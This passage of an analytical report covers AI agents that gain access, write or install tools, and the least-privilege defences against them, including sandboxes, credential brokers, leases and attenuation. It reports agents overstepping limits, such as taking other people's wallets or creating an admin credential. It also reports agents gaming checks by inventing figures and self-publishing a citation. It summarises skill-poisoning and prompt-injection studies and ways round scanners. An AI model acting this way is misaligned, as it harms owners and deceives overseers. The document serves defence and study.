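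Most ways of valuing the rooms therefore favour the door that leaves more options open, and a password is rather like that door. The theorem applies to agents that choose perfectly for their goals, in environments with suitable symmetries. Language models don't choose perfectly, so the theorem gives a reason to look for access-seeking in them but doesn't prove that they seek access.

The other explanation is how companies train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends mainly on finishing, a model that finds a way around a broken tool will score higher than one that stops to ask for help. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI's *Hugging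 Face Incident Technical Report* lists reinforcement learning among the areas where the company is working on alignment.

The two explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about when an agent will take access and how much it will take. If access is useful for almost any goal, a capable agent should sometimes take it while the work is going smoothly, take more than the job needs, and keep it for later. If training has taught the agent to get around obstacles, it should mostly take access when it is stuck, take about as much as it needs to continue, and cut other corners too.

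In the wallet case, the model turned to other people's wallets only after the faucets had failed, and Protos reports that the wallet it chose held just enough for the deployment. This fits the training explanation. But the model may have had no use for money after the task, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have built up a reserve in a longer job.

The county earnings case better distinguishes the two explanations. Both predict that a model would use a stray key, but inventing the figures gave the model no money, access or other resource and only made an unfinished task look finished. In another of OpenAI's six cases, a model found the right list of large lakes but had no web page to cite for it, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A model that had learned to satisfy whatever checks its work would both invent the figures and create the source.

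Controlled tests also suggest that agents take extra access to finish their tasks. When Parkinson and colleagues let every tool work the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. When tools returned temporary errors, the rates of using one too early were 56.6% and 63.4%. They ran this comparison only on the smaller models, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't react to errors this way. Yang and colleagues also found that most models bypassed safeguards or used administrator powers more often than they chose tools that affected extra people or systems. Bypassing a safeguard helps an agent finish a task, but affecting more people usually doesn't. An agent that wanted power in general might be expected to do both.

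The case of the model that made itself a new administrator credential fits the first explanation better than the other cases do, because such a credential can be useful for many later purposes. But the model was being tested on its ability to break into systems, so making the credential may just have been the next step in the test. OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to their attempts to complete the evaluations. The company knows far more than outsiders about how it trained the agents, but it also has a reason to prefer an explanation that better training could fix.

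These explanations may overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training for success could give a model goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain capabilities that are useful in general. Training would then have produced the general interest in access that Omohundro described. If so, fixing the broken tools would remove an agent's immediate reason to take a key, but the agent would still want one.

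So far, the evidence favours the explanation that agents learned in training to get around obstacles, but the tests were poorly suited to finding agents that collect access before they need it. ToolPrivBench ends after five turns, which gives an agent little reason to save anything for later. A better experiment would give an agent a tool library, a long series of easy tasks, and a working credential in plain view that none of the early tasks required. If the agent copied the credential into its library anyway, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as a learned habit of getting around obstacles.

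## Defects and malicious code in tools that agents make or adopt

If an agent writes a tool with a security hole, or installs a program that contains hidden malicious code, an outsider may be able to use the agent's authority. This can happen even if the operator set the permissions sensibly and the agent did only what its user asked, without seeking more access for itself.

Suppose a supplier sends the small firm a year of invoices in one archive file. The bookkeeping agent writes a short program to unpack it, saves the program, and reuses it when the next archive arrives. If the agent wrote the program carelessly, anyone who can send the firm an archive may be able to change files elsewhere on the owner's computer.

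### Flaws in tools the agent wrote

In 2025, Shao and colleagues tested agents in 25 cases, each built around a different known type of security weakness. They gave the agent two similar tasks in each case. The first was harmless, and the agent could make a tool for it and save the tool as an MCP service. The second called for more care, and the agent could reuse the saved tool.

In one case, the first task is to extract an archive into a given folder, and the second is to extract another archive, possibly from someone malicious, into the current folder. The name of each file in an archive also determines where it goes. A name that starts with "../" points to the folder above, so a program that follows such names without checking them will write outside the chosen folder and may overwrite a system file. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, because whoever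 prepared the archive decides what the agent writes and where.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the record of each second task and judged whether the agent had worked safely. It attributed each failure either to a flaw in the saved tool or to unsafe use of a sound tool. Unsafe use usually meant that the agent had skipped a check that the new task needed.

| Model | Flawed tool | Unsafe use of a sound tool | Total unsafe |
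|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 28% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 32% | 56% |
| Mean | 34.5% | 31.0% | 65.5% |

The average rate across the eight models in this experiment was 65.5%. People often quote 76% because Shao and colleagues give that figure in their introduction, but it is the result for GPT-4o alone, the worst of the eight. Neither figure estimates how many of an agent's everyday tools are unsafe, since every case was designed around a weakness. With 25 cases, each one changes a model's rate by four percentage points, so most of the differences between models are only one or two cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest rate, was also the judge.

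The split between the two kinds of failure matters more to an operator than the ranking, because inspecting every tool in the library would have missed the cause of nearly half of the failures. In those cases the tool had no defects, and the agent made the mistake later, when it applied the tool to a new job.

Shao and colleagues also wrote five more ordinary cases, which show how a tool that suits one job may not suit the next. In one, with no attacker involved, the agent removed personal details from a customer database and saved a tool that removes a fixed list of details, such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records going to a commercial team. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. In another, also without an attacker, the agent first has to share a poster and an agenda for a public event through a public link,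 and then has to send a draft of the company's internal financial report to its board. If it reuses the first tool, anyone who gets the link can read the report.

An agent can also leak credentials by saving them in its memory. Lin and colleagues found that Hermes, the agent that writes its own skills without asking, saved raw conversations there, including any passwords or API keys that users had typed. A later session could then retrieve them, even another person's session if several people shared the agent. OpenClaw's memory system removed credentials before saving.

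### Malicious code in tools the agent installs

In their second tool experiment, Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would notice malicious code in software they were about to adopt. They used a language model to insert harmful code into eight popular GitHub projects so that it looked like part of the original. This produced 371 malicious samples, all of them altered versions of those eight projects. They then gave the samples to six models as text and instructed them to package each one as an MCP tool.

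Qwen3-235B did best, refusing 27 of the 371 samples (7.28%). Qwen2.5-72B refused 18, Gemini 2.5 Flash 10, and GPT-4o mini 8. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B each refused one. The average refusal rate was about 2.9%.

The instructions probably lowered these rates, because they told the model to read mainly the project's readme, a file of introductory notes, and to use the code only for reference and checking. A model that obeyed would have paid little attention to the files containing the malicious code. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to assess the project's safety and refuse if it was unsafe, refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% with Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only two models for which they report this comparison.

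These models could evidently recognise much of the malicious code when told to look for it. But the better of the two still accepted about 115 of the samples, and an attacker needs only one to get through. The figures cover only malicious samples, so they don't measure how many harmless projects the same instruction would make a model reject.

Both experiments used only models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may fail at different rates. The 2026 experiments on saved skills use newer models but test other kinds of attack, so they don't directly show whether these rates have changed.

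Malicious skills seem to be rare in public collections. Wu and colleagues cite an audit that found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 from online marketplaces, or about one in 630. An agent that picked a skill at random would be unlikely to get a malicious one, but agents choose skills by their descriptions, and an attacker can write a description that matches a common task.

A single malicious skill can do a lot of harm on a personal computer because programs like OpenClaw run with the user's full privileges, so the skill doesn't need to escape a sandbox. The program that runs the skill can also have vulnerabilities. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* collects 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's own code.

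### Getting the agent to write the malicious tool

If an agent turns its experiences into skills, an outsider can try to influence those experiences so that the agent writes a harmful skill itself, without having to persuade it to install anything.

Lin and colleagues tested 40 harmful payloads on Hermes and OpenClaw in June 2026, with GPT-5 as the model in both. Each of four aims had ten payloads: changing the agent's behaviour, exposing secrets, disrupting its service and violating privacy. They ran each payload three times. A payload could enter Hermes through a skill that the user installed from the public hub, or through one that a background process wrote after reviewing past conversations. Hermes scans skills from the hub but normally does not scan those written by the background process.

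The background process saved all 40 payloads as skills. In one example, the user had only asked the agent to work with a document. The agent retrieved a document that contained hidden instructions, and the background process then wrote a skill that appeared to check login tokens but also sent them to an outside address.

The scanner did little better on the install route, where it did run. It blocked one of the 40 payloads and flagged three others in one run out of three, but those still got through. Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that the scanner blocked 2.5% of attacks on the background route. Their detailed results list that single block under the install route, which makes more sense because the scanner doesn't run on the background route.

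OpenClaw saved none of the 40 and instead queued each one as a proposal that needed the user's approval. This is good evidence for having a queue, but the test stopped before anyone decided whether to approve the proposals. A busy user might well approve a skill that looks like a routine for checking tokens. The Hermes result has a similar limit. Lin and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the skill was saved, so their figure doesn't measure how often such skills would cause harm.

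#### Copying from a shared library

Wu and colleagues designed an attack called EVOMAL that exploits the way a coding agent uses stored skills as examples when it writes a new one. If an example is malicious, the agent may copy the harmful part into its own skill without running the original. The researchers call this self-poisoning.

Wu and colleagues put eight malicious skills into a library with 232 harmless ones. The malicious skills contained code that tried to send secrets from the computer to a server, wrapped in code that looked like a standard part of every skill. The researchers then gave six models 153 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the agent saw the source code of the five most similar skills and had to write a reusable tool. The attacker had no access to the model or its instructions and did not know which tasks would come up.

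The agents copied this material into a new skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. This added 31 to 64 malicious skills to the original eight, and nearly every copy ran and contacted the server. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate, although it was the largest model tested. It still copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks without the wrapper, so the attacker's disguise accounts for most, but not all, of the effect.

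The set-up favoured the attack, because the agent had to write a tool every time and the planted skills would seem relevant to the tasks. On all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 41.8% to 25.8%. Wu and colleagues also report a rate of 86.7% for skills with descriptions aimed at one family of tasks, but that figure comes from one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on 15 tasks. A control without the wrapper or the harmful code scored 46.7% on the same tasks, a difference of six tasks. Across the 85 tasks in all three families they tried, targeted skills succeeded in 35.3% to 63.5% of cases.

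A fixed warning in the agent's instructions reduced the rate to 6.7% or less, with no significant loss in completed tasks. The safety prompt in the experiment by Shao and colleagues also had a large effect. Wu and colleagues call their warning a soft control that depends on the model and recommend combining it with a quarantine for new skills.

#### Planting a skill through conversation

Someone who can talk to the agent can more directly try to teach it a harmful skill. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill Injection*, wrote 800 conversations in which a user asks for harmful help, an assistant provides it, and the user praises the answer and asks the agent to keep it as a skill. They gave these conversations, presented as ordinary past ones, to three agents that learn from experience (AutoSkill, Voyager and ExpeL). They then checked in a new session whether the skill was still there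 and affected the answers.

In the main test, on AutoSkill with GPT-4o-mini, researchers planted a harmful skill in 43.5% of cases within four attempts. Attempts to make a stored skill more harmful succeeded in 54.6% of cases, and attempts to reinforce it as normal behaviour succeeded in 49.9%. All three figures come from the same sequence of attacks on one agent using one fairly weak model.

The planted skills also changed how the agents later answered mild-looking questions. The share of harmful answers rose from 6.5% to 19.2% with AutoSkill, from 5.5% to 32.5% with Voyager and from 8.8% to 15.2% with ExpeL. ExpeL also became much less useful, because its refusal rate rose from 16.2% to 51.0%.

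Results on newer models varied widely. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the attacks and was the target, 79.4% of attempts to plant a skill succeeded, compared with 19.9% with GPT-5.4. The success rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. Those written by GPT-4o-mini succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro less than 13% of the time.

Kim and colleagues measured harmful answers but didn't show that an agent gained access to anything. The planted skills produced harmful answers 19.2% of the time, compared with 33.6% for PAIR, a method that keeps rewording a request until the model complies. Unlike a reworded request, though, a planted skill can affect later conversations. This matters most if several people share an agent, because one person's conversation could change how the agent works for everyone else.

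### The ratchet claim

Lin and colleagues argue that tool libraries act like a ratchet, because a dangerous tool that proves useful will stay in the library through every later version of the agent. They also argue that an agent that redesigns itself by keeping whichever version performs best will tend to lose its safety checks, because the checks take time and lead to refusals. They call these drawbacks the "safety tax".

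On this view, an agent slowly gains power and loses restraints without any single change looking alarming. A reviewer who compares the agent with its previous version may find only a small difference, but might discover that a safety check is gone by comparing it with the version from ten updates ago.

Lin and colleagues reach both conclusions by reasoning about how such systems work. Their test on Hermes shows that harmful skills get into a library easily, but it doesn't show that they stay there for months or measure whether agents drop checks to save time.

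Wu and colleagues provide the best measurement of whether bad tools persist. They ran EVOMAL for five further rounds, each time replacing half of the library, mostly with skills the agent had just written. After the first round, they removed the attacker's eight skills. If the ratchet claim held in all cases, the infection should have survived in every model.

The copying persisted with three of the six models. Its rate rose to 68% with Qwen3-Coder-Next, although none of the attacker's own skills remained, rose slightly to 29.4% with Gemma 4, and held steady with Devstral. It dropped to the baseline at once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, and declined slowly with GPT-OSS. The difference seems to depend on how general the agent's skills were. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote broadly useful skills that were repeatedly retrieved as examples for other tasks, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote skills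 so specific that they were never retrieved for later tasks. This partly supports Lin and colleagues, since the useful tools were the ones that lasted, but it also shows that a bad tool can disappear without anyone looking for it.

The closest evidence for the claim about safety checks is another experiment by Shao and colleagues. They used a program called AFlow to improve an agent's way of working over 20 rounds, judging it only by how well it wrote code. The agent's refusal rate for malicious software requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. It had learned to make three attempts and tended to choose the most detailed one, which was sometimes the most harmful. Optimising for performance made the agent less safe, but not in the way the "safety tax" argument predicts, which is by removing checks because they are slow. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task.

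#### Removing and reviewing tools

Operators can remove tools, and some programs already do. OpenClaw, for example, archives unused skills, which clears out forgotten tools but misses the ones Lin and colleagues are worried about. If the bookkeeping agent has a program that pays suppliers every month, that program will never count as unused, however dangerous it is. An expiry date that applies regardless of use would catch it.

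The drawback of expiry is that the agent has to write a replacement. Wu and colleagues varied how quickly the library changed while the attacker's skills were still in it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate of copying stayed near its original level when a quarter of the other skills were replaced in each round. Replacing half raised it to about 53%, and replacing three quarters raised it to 60.1%, and that rate was still rising when the test ended. The agent wrote the replacements after reading infected examples, so an operator who suspects an infection has to clean the library before the agent writes anything new.

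Review can help with unintentional flaws. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents write small programs that check other agents' actions for danger. Over 20% of these safety tools had security flaws at first, on average, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o. A separate auditing agent then examined the tools before the system could reuse them. This reduced the share of flawed tools from 15.89% to 1.87% on financial tasks with GPT-4o, and from 44.78% to 8.20% on programming tasks with DeepSeek. A language model did the grading, so both it and the auditor may have missed some flaws.

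Disguised code is harder to catch, and the Hermes scanner succeeded in only one of 40 cases. Wu and colleagues found that a code scanner's detection rate fell to 25% after an attacker changed a single line. Reviewers also need to know where a tool came from and who else has it. Lin and colleagues report that Hermes kept no record of where its approved skills came from and had no way to restore an earlier version after passing them on to other agents. If one of those skills turned out to be malicious, the operator would have trouble finding every copy.

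Cancelling a credential, such as the key to the firm's payment service, removes the need to search for copies of the tool, because it also disables any malicious version. The agent keeps the tool but loses the access that made it dangerous, so that access can be reversed in a few minutes.

Cancelling a credential stops only the tools that need one. The program that unpacks archives needs no credential, because it uses the agent's ordinary permission to write files. A program that copies the bank statements to a website doesn't need one either. To stop either program, the owner has to find and delete it, or take away the agent's access to the files or the internet.

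## Applying least privilege to agents that make tools

Least privilege is hard to apply to the bookkeeping agent because the firm's owner lets it write its own programs so she doesn't have to work out in advance which ones the bookkeeping requires.

The access an agent needs can also change from one request to the next. The coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe needs only read access to summarise the open issues in one repository. If the user then asks it to fix a failing build, it has to write code, and the next request may involve another repository.

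The owner can limit an agent's access without predicting which programs it will write. She has to decide which files, websites and accounts any program may touch, and she knows a good deal about those. She can also start by granting very little access and add more as the work requires it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol recommends this approach.

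The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, extends the principle beyond access. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, recommends "least agency", meaning that an operator should give an agent no more autonomy than the job needs. On that view, an operator should let an agent write and keep programs only if the job requires it.

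### Where an operator can set limits

An operator can restrict an agent's tools at several levels. The table gives a possible rule at each level for the bookkeeping agent.

| What the operator limits | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | The agent has no email tool |
| When it may call them | It can look up payments only during a task about an invoice |
| With what arguments | The search tool accepts a payee's name but no account numbers |
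| What data comes back | The office manager's requests return statements without the salaries |
| What it passes to helper agents | A helper that looks up suppliers can't open the statements |

Many products control only which tools an agent can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they had this control but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised. Unless a developer adds that check, an agent with access to a refund tool can refund anyone.

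Tools added later need the same checks as the original ones. In *AGENTAO*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) list as a threat any plugin, skill or helper agent that lets an agent do more than its user expected. Their software sends all such additions through one permission system, but they don't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

#### Hiding tools

AgenTRIM, a system that Parkinson and colleagues describe in a sentence, restricts which tools the agent can see at each step. Risk-aware causal gating, the method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, does this too, and it also takes risk into account. It looks for a series of tools that leads to the goal and gives each possible series $\pi$ a score:

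$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} r_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of points added for using tool $i$, which is 1 in the experiments. The risk $r_i$ is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high, and the operator chooses $\lambda$, the weight given to risk. With $\lambda = 2$, a high-risk tool adds eight points for risk, so the method will take up to seven extra low-risk steps to avoid using one. It picks the series of tools with the lowest score, then hides each risky tool in that series until a trusted step, such as the user confirming a payment, has authorised it.

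The test used simulated tasks and a simple program that followed every planted instruction if the tool it required was visible. With all 100 tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only the tools needed next, without regard to risk, reduced the success rate to 25%, and gating reduced it to zero without causing any of the 182 tasks to fail. The rate also fell from 25% to zero with seven real language models. With $\lambda = 0.5$, however, the method completed only 89% of tasks and blocked half of those that needed a risky tool.

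The same two researchers designed the method, the tasks and the attacks. The 25% figure is the share of attack tasks in which they had put a dangerous shortcut. Hiding tools also provides little protection if the agent can run arbitrary code.

#### Restricting arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent can use and what arguments it can pass to them. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by email. A language model reads the request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes a wider policy. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole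 inbox to a stranger, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

Progent treats wider and narrower policies differently. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A conventional program checks whether a proposed policy would allow any new calls, without using a language model. If it would, the policy needs approval from a person or from a rule the operator has set. An attacker may trick the model into proposing a wider policy, but that policy won't take effect without approval.

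Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and files an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. A defence that could only hide whole tools let more attacks through, and agents using it completed fewer tasks, because it had to either remove a useful tool or allow the agent to call it with any arguments.

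To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every wider policy automatically in these tests. The main results therefore measure how well a model writes policies, not how much the approval step adds. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

Progent's guarantee weakens if an agent makes its own tools. The guarantee covers the set of tool calls, but a call to a code-running tool can contain any program. If the policy lets the agent run whatever Python code it writes, the agent can make new tools without enlarging $A(P)$, so none of them will need approval. The operator then has to limit what the agent's programs can access when they run.

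### Limits on the running program

A harness can apply the same steps to every program the agent runs, whether the agent wrote it a minute ago or a year ago:

1. Start the program in a new process with no access to the user's files or the network.
2. Attach the files that the current task needs, for reading only, and an empty folder for the results.
3. Send any network traffic through a separate program, called a proxy, that passes on requests only to addresses on a list.
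4. End the process when the program finishes, and keep only the results.

The harness runs and stores its settings outside the process, so the agent's programs can't edit them. Nobody has to understand a new program or trust its description, because the limits depend only on the task.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. An operator may save effort by using one fixed sandbox for every task, but its limits will be too tight for some and too loose for others.

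*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed sandbox on three pairs of cases, each with a harmless version and a harmful one. The sandbox blocked a settings-file change that the user had requested. It also let a tool send out statistics about private code and let an agent publish a file containing an API key, because the network had to stay open for other work.

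### Credentials that the agent never holds

Process limits don't help much if a program has a key to a service that it is allowed to contact. The operator can avoid this by keeping all keys in a credential broker, a separate service that the agent can send requests to but can't read. For example, the agent might request a list of unpaid invoices. The broker checks that the current task allows this, then either fetches the list itself or gives the agent a token that permits only this action and expires soon afterwards. The long-lived key never appears in the model's input, in a file or in a saved tool, so the agent can't copy it.

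*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a broad token with tokens that name the permitted actions and resources. A reviewed file sets the permissions for each task, the model can't extend them, and the service checks every request before acting on it. One version also ties the token to a private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. This version passed all eight planned checks, which included a stolen token and a repeated request. The checks show that the software works as designed, but the researchers had to supply the right permissions for each task.

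Other systems try to work out which permissions a task needs. MiniScope uses the hierarchy of OAuth scopes, in which a broad scope includes narrower ones, and calculates the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether there is only one such combination. If there are several, which one counts as "least" privilege depends on how someone set the weights. PAuth, from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), replaces permission for a kind of operation, such as making transfers, with permission for the particular task the user described. It treats the agent as untrusted.

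#### Leasing access

Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, elastic least privilege, lends access to an agent for a limited time. The agent always has a small baseline of access. It can request more, up to an outer limit that the owner has set, and a separate issuer grants each addition as a lease. The longest possible lease is

$$\ell_{\max} = \frac{L}{w},$$

where $w$ measures how much the access allows the agent to change. In their example, $L$ is 60 minutes and $w$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A lease can therefore last an hour for reading, 20 minutes for writing and just under seven minutes for administering.

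Each lease uses up a budget that refills slowly. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a combination that the organisation forbids, such as having untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out all in one session. If $\phi$ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the issuer multiplies the price by

$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}.$$

Having one of the three elements multiplies the price of access by 1.5, and having two multiplies it by three. The agent can't get the third. Giving up access to private data doesn't reset the count, because the model may still have the data in its input.

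In a simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, a planted instruction makes the coding assistant collect its user's private code and try to publish it. The assistant gets access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, but the issuer refuses both attempts to publish. The authors chose the numbers to show how the scheme works and don't present them as evidence. Their experiment with privilege labels did not test the leases, the budget or the forbidden combinations.

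### Attenuation

Attenuation means passing on a permission only in equal or narrower form. For an agent that makes tools, it means that a new tool never gets more access than the agent had for the task in which it made the tool. The harness can record this access, $A_{\text{tool}}$, when it saves the tool. When the tool runs again, its access is

$$A_{\text{run}} = A_{\text{tool}} \cap A_{\text{task}},$$

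which is whatever appears both in the saved record and in the permissions for the current task.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent saves its bank-statement program in January with permission to read the statements. If the owner connects her email account in April, the program still can't read her email, because its saved permissions don't include it. This avoids the problem with Hardy's compiler, whose correct code became dangerous after the staff gave it new authority. If the owner withdraws the agent's access to the statements in June, the program loses access too.

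The same rule works for helper agents. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the program that runs a coding agent sets a ceiling on access for the whole task before the agent reads any project files, so malicious text in those files can't influence the ceiling. When the agent hands part of the work to a helper, it proposes the helper's access, which must stay within the ceiling.

Attenuation doesn't prevent harmful combinations of tools. One tool may be allowed to read the statements and write a summary to the results folder, while another may be allowed to upload that folder to a website. Neither has more access than its maker had, but together they can publish the firm's bank details. To prevent this, the operator also needs a rule about combinations that covers the whole session, like the one in elastic least privilege.

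### Analysing a tool before admitting it

An operator can also check what a tool can do before the agent adds it to the library. Adam and colleagues at Brown University built a system in which an analysis program follows every path through a tool's code and lists its effects, such as reading files, writing files or using the network. The agent's software compares this list with the policy before each call. The analysis doesn't have to judge whether the code is malicious, a task the scanner in Hermes did badly.

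The main example is a tool described as writing text to a file. It also sends usage statistics over the network, which the description doesn't mention. The analysis finds both effects, so a policy against network use will block the tool.

The analysis can't determine which file the tool will write to, because the agent supplies the file name only when it calls the tool. The tool's code must therefore write through a small sandbox that receives limits specific to that call. The analysis checks that the code uses the sandbox and can't change the limits.

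On the three pairs of cases, this combination allowed all the harmless versions and blocked all the harmful ones. Analysis alone also blocked every harmful version, but it rejected one harmless version. This is only a demonstration, because it covered six cases and the researchers assumed the policy was correct.

The prototype works on tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make programs easier to analyse. Agents often write Python, though. Adam and colleagues expect that an analysis of Python would have to be more cautious and would reject more good tools. The analysis also can't track what happens inside shell commands, databases or websites.

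Their design may suit agents that make tools better than it suits human developers, though nobody seems to have tested this. A developer with hundreds of old tools has to rewrite each one to use the small sandboxes, which is tedious. An agent making a new tool can read the analyser's error message and fix the program in about a minute.

### Expiry and review

An agent can keep a permission it no longer needs even if the system checks every call. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorization at each call from least privilege over the whole life of a permission. If the bookkeeping agent got access to the payment records in February and hasn't needed them since, a check in August will still correctly find that it has permission.

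The operator can give each saved tool's permissions an end date and keep the code. After that date, any task that uses the tool needs a new justification for that access, but the agent doesn't have to write a replacement. This avoids the problem that Wu and colleagues found when agents rewrote their tools while looking at infected examples.

Parkinson and colleagues also suggest regular reviews of the baseline. If an agent hasn't used a permission for some time, the system proposes removing it. If the agent has leased the same access in most of its recent tasks, the system proposes making it permanent, and the owner decides. They warn that frequent need doesn't prove that permanent access is safe, and that an owner may approve many additions that each seem reasonable but together give the agent far too much access.

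### The bookkeeping agent under these rules

In January the office manager asks for last year's spending by category. The agent writes a program to calculate it, and the harness runs the program with access to the bank statements only and no network connection. When the agent saves the program, the harness records that it may read bank statements and do nothing else.

The agent still has to look up suppliers it doesn't recognise. Under the rule about combinations, it can't search the web in a session where it has read the statements, because a search sends information out and brings untrusted text in. So a fixed program extracts the payees' names and passes them to a helper agent, which can search the web but has never read the statements. This is slower, and someone has to set it up, but no account numbers reach a website.

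In February the office manager asks why a supplier's invoice is still unpaid. The answer could be in any file, so the owner lets the agent search the whole folder, where it finds the contractor's old key. The agent writes a short program to check the account, but the program can't connect because the payment service isn't on the proxy's list. The agent then requests permission from the broker to read the payment records. The owner grants access for an hour, and the agent finds that the payment bounced. When the office manager writes "please settle it", the broker denies the request and refers it to the owner, because the task includes no permission to pay.

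| How the agent could gain power | What prevents it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Using access it already had | Limits on each process | The owner attaches a file that the task doesn't need |
| Combining permitted tools | A session-wide rule about combinations | The office manager copies the results somewhere else |
| Finding a credential | The broker and the list of permitted addresses | A stray key works at a permitted address |
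| Changing its own limits | Settings stored outside the process | A person loosens the settings |

The contractor's key is still the weak point. The broker controls only the credentials it issues, and Parkinson and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover any credential missing from the declared set-up. If the firm also received its invoices from the payment service's address, the proxy would have to allow that address, and the old key would work. Whatever other protections she has, the owner should search the folder for keys before connecting it and cancel any she finds.

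### How far the tests apply

The three systems with measured results all blocked most or all of the attacks they faced.

| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Ordinary work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little or none |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3%, 3.9% | Little or none |
| Risk-aware causal gating, $\lambda = 2$ | Its developers' simulated tasks | 100%, 0% | None |
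| Brown University sandboxes | Three pairs of cases | 3 of 3, 0 of 3 | None |

All of these tests used tools written by people rather than by the agent, and in most of them an outsider had planted malicious instructions. They are good evidence that limits outside the model can stop a misled agent from misusing known tools. The case for applying process limits and attenuation to self-made tools rests mainly on reasoning about operating systems. That reasoning is sound but limited, and no test has measured how much useful work a tool-making agent would lose under these restrictions.

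### Blocked work

Goel notes that a sandbox may block legitimate work that needs broader access, and that a mistake in a policy may break something or create a new vulnerability. The small losses in the Progent tests are reassuring, but many of the benchmark's tasks have clearly stated goals, which makes it easier to predict what access they need. "Find out why this invoice is unpaid" is a vaguer request, and the owner had to give the agent access to the whole folder for it.

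A refusal can also encourage the agent to look for another way to do what was blocked. By default, Progent explains why it blocked a call and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps when the blocked call was a harmless mistake. But OpenAI's model began looking for other people's wallets after the permitted sources of test currency had failed, so this may be bad advice for an agent that can write its own tools. Progent can also end the task or ask the user what to do, which seems safer when money or credentials are involved.

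### Approving requests without reading them

Many of these rules rely on a person to approve requests, and people often do so without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a better test described in the same article, a research firm paid 1,053 people to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The participants worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual.

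Nearly half of those who use the agent from a command line had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered every program written in Python or another general-purpose language. If an agent writes its own tools, such a rule approves in advance every tool it writes in that language.

Anthropic's solution is to have a second model check each action. This check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the people did. But the company was using the comparison to justify a change to its own product, and independent researchers haven't repeated it.

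Operators can also ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read some of what they are asked to approve. In the Progent tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, the system combined requests for 22 private repositories into one, which might lead an owner to question why an agent needs them to summarise public comments. Parkinson and colleagues recommend writing the explanation for a request from facts that the issuer holds, because a planted instruction could have shaped the agent's own explanation.

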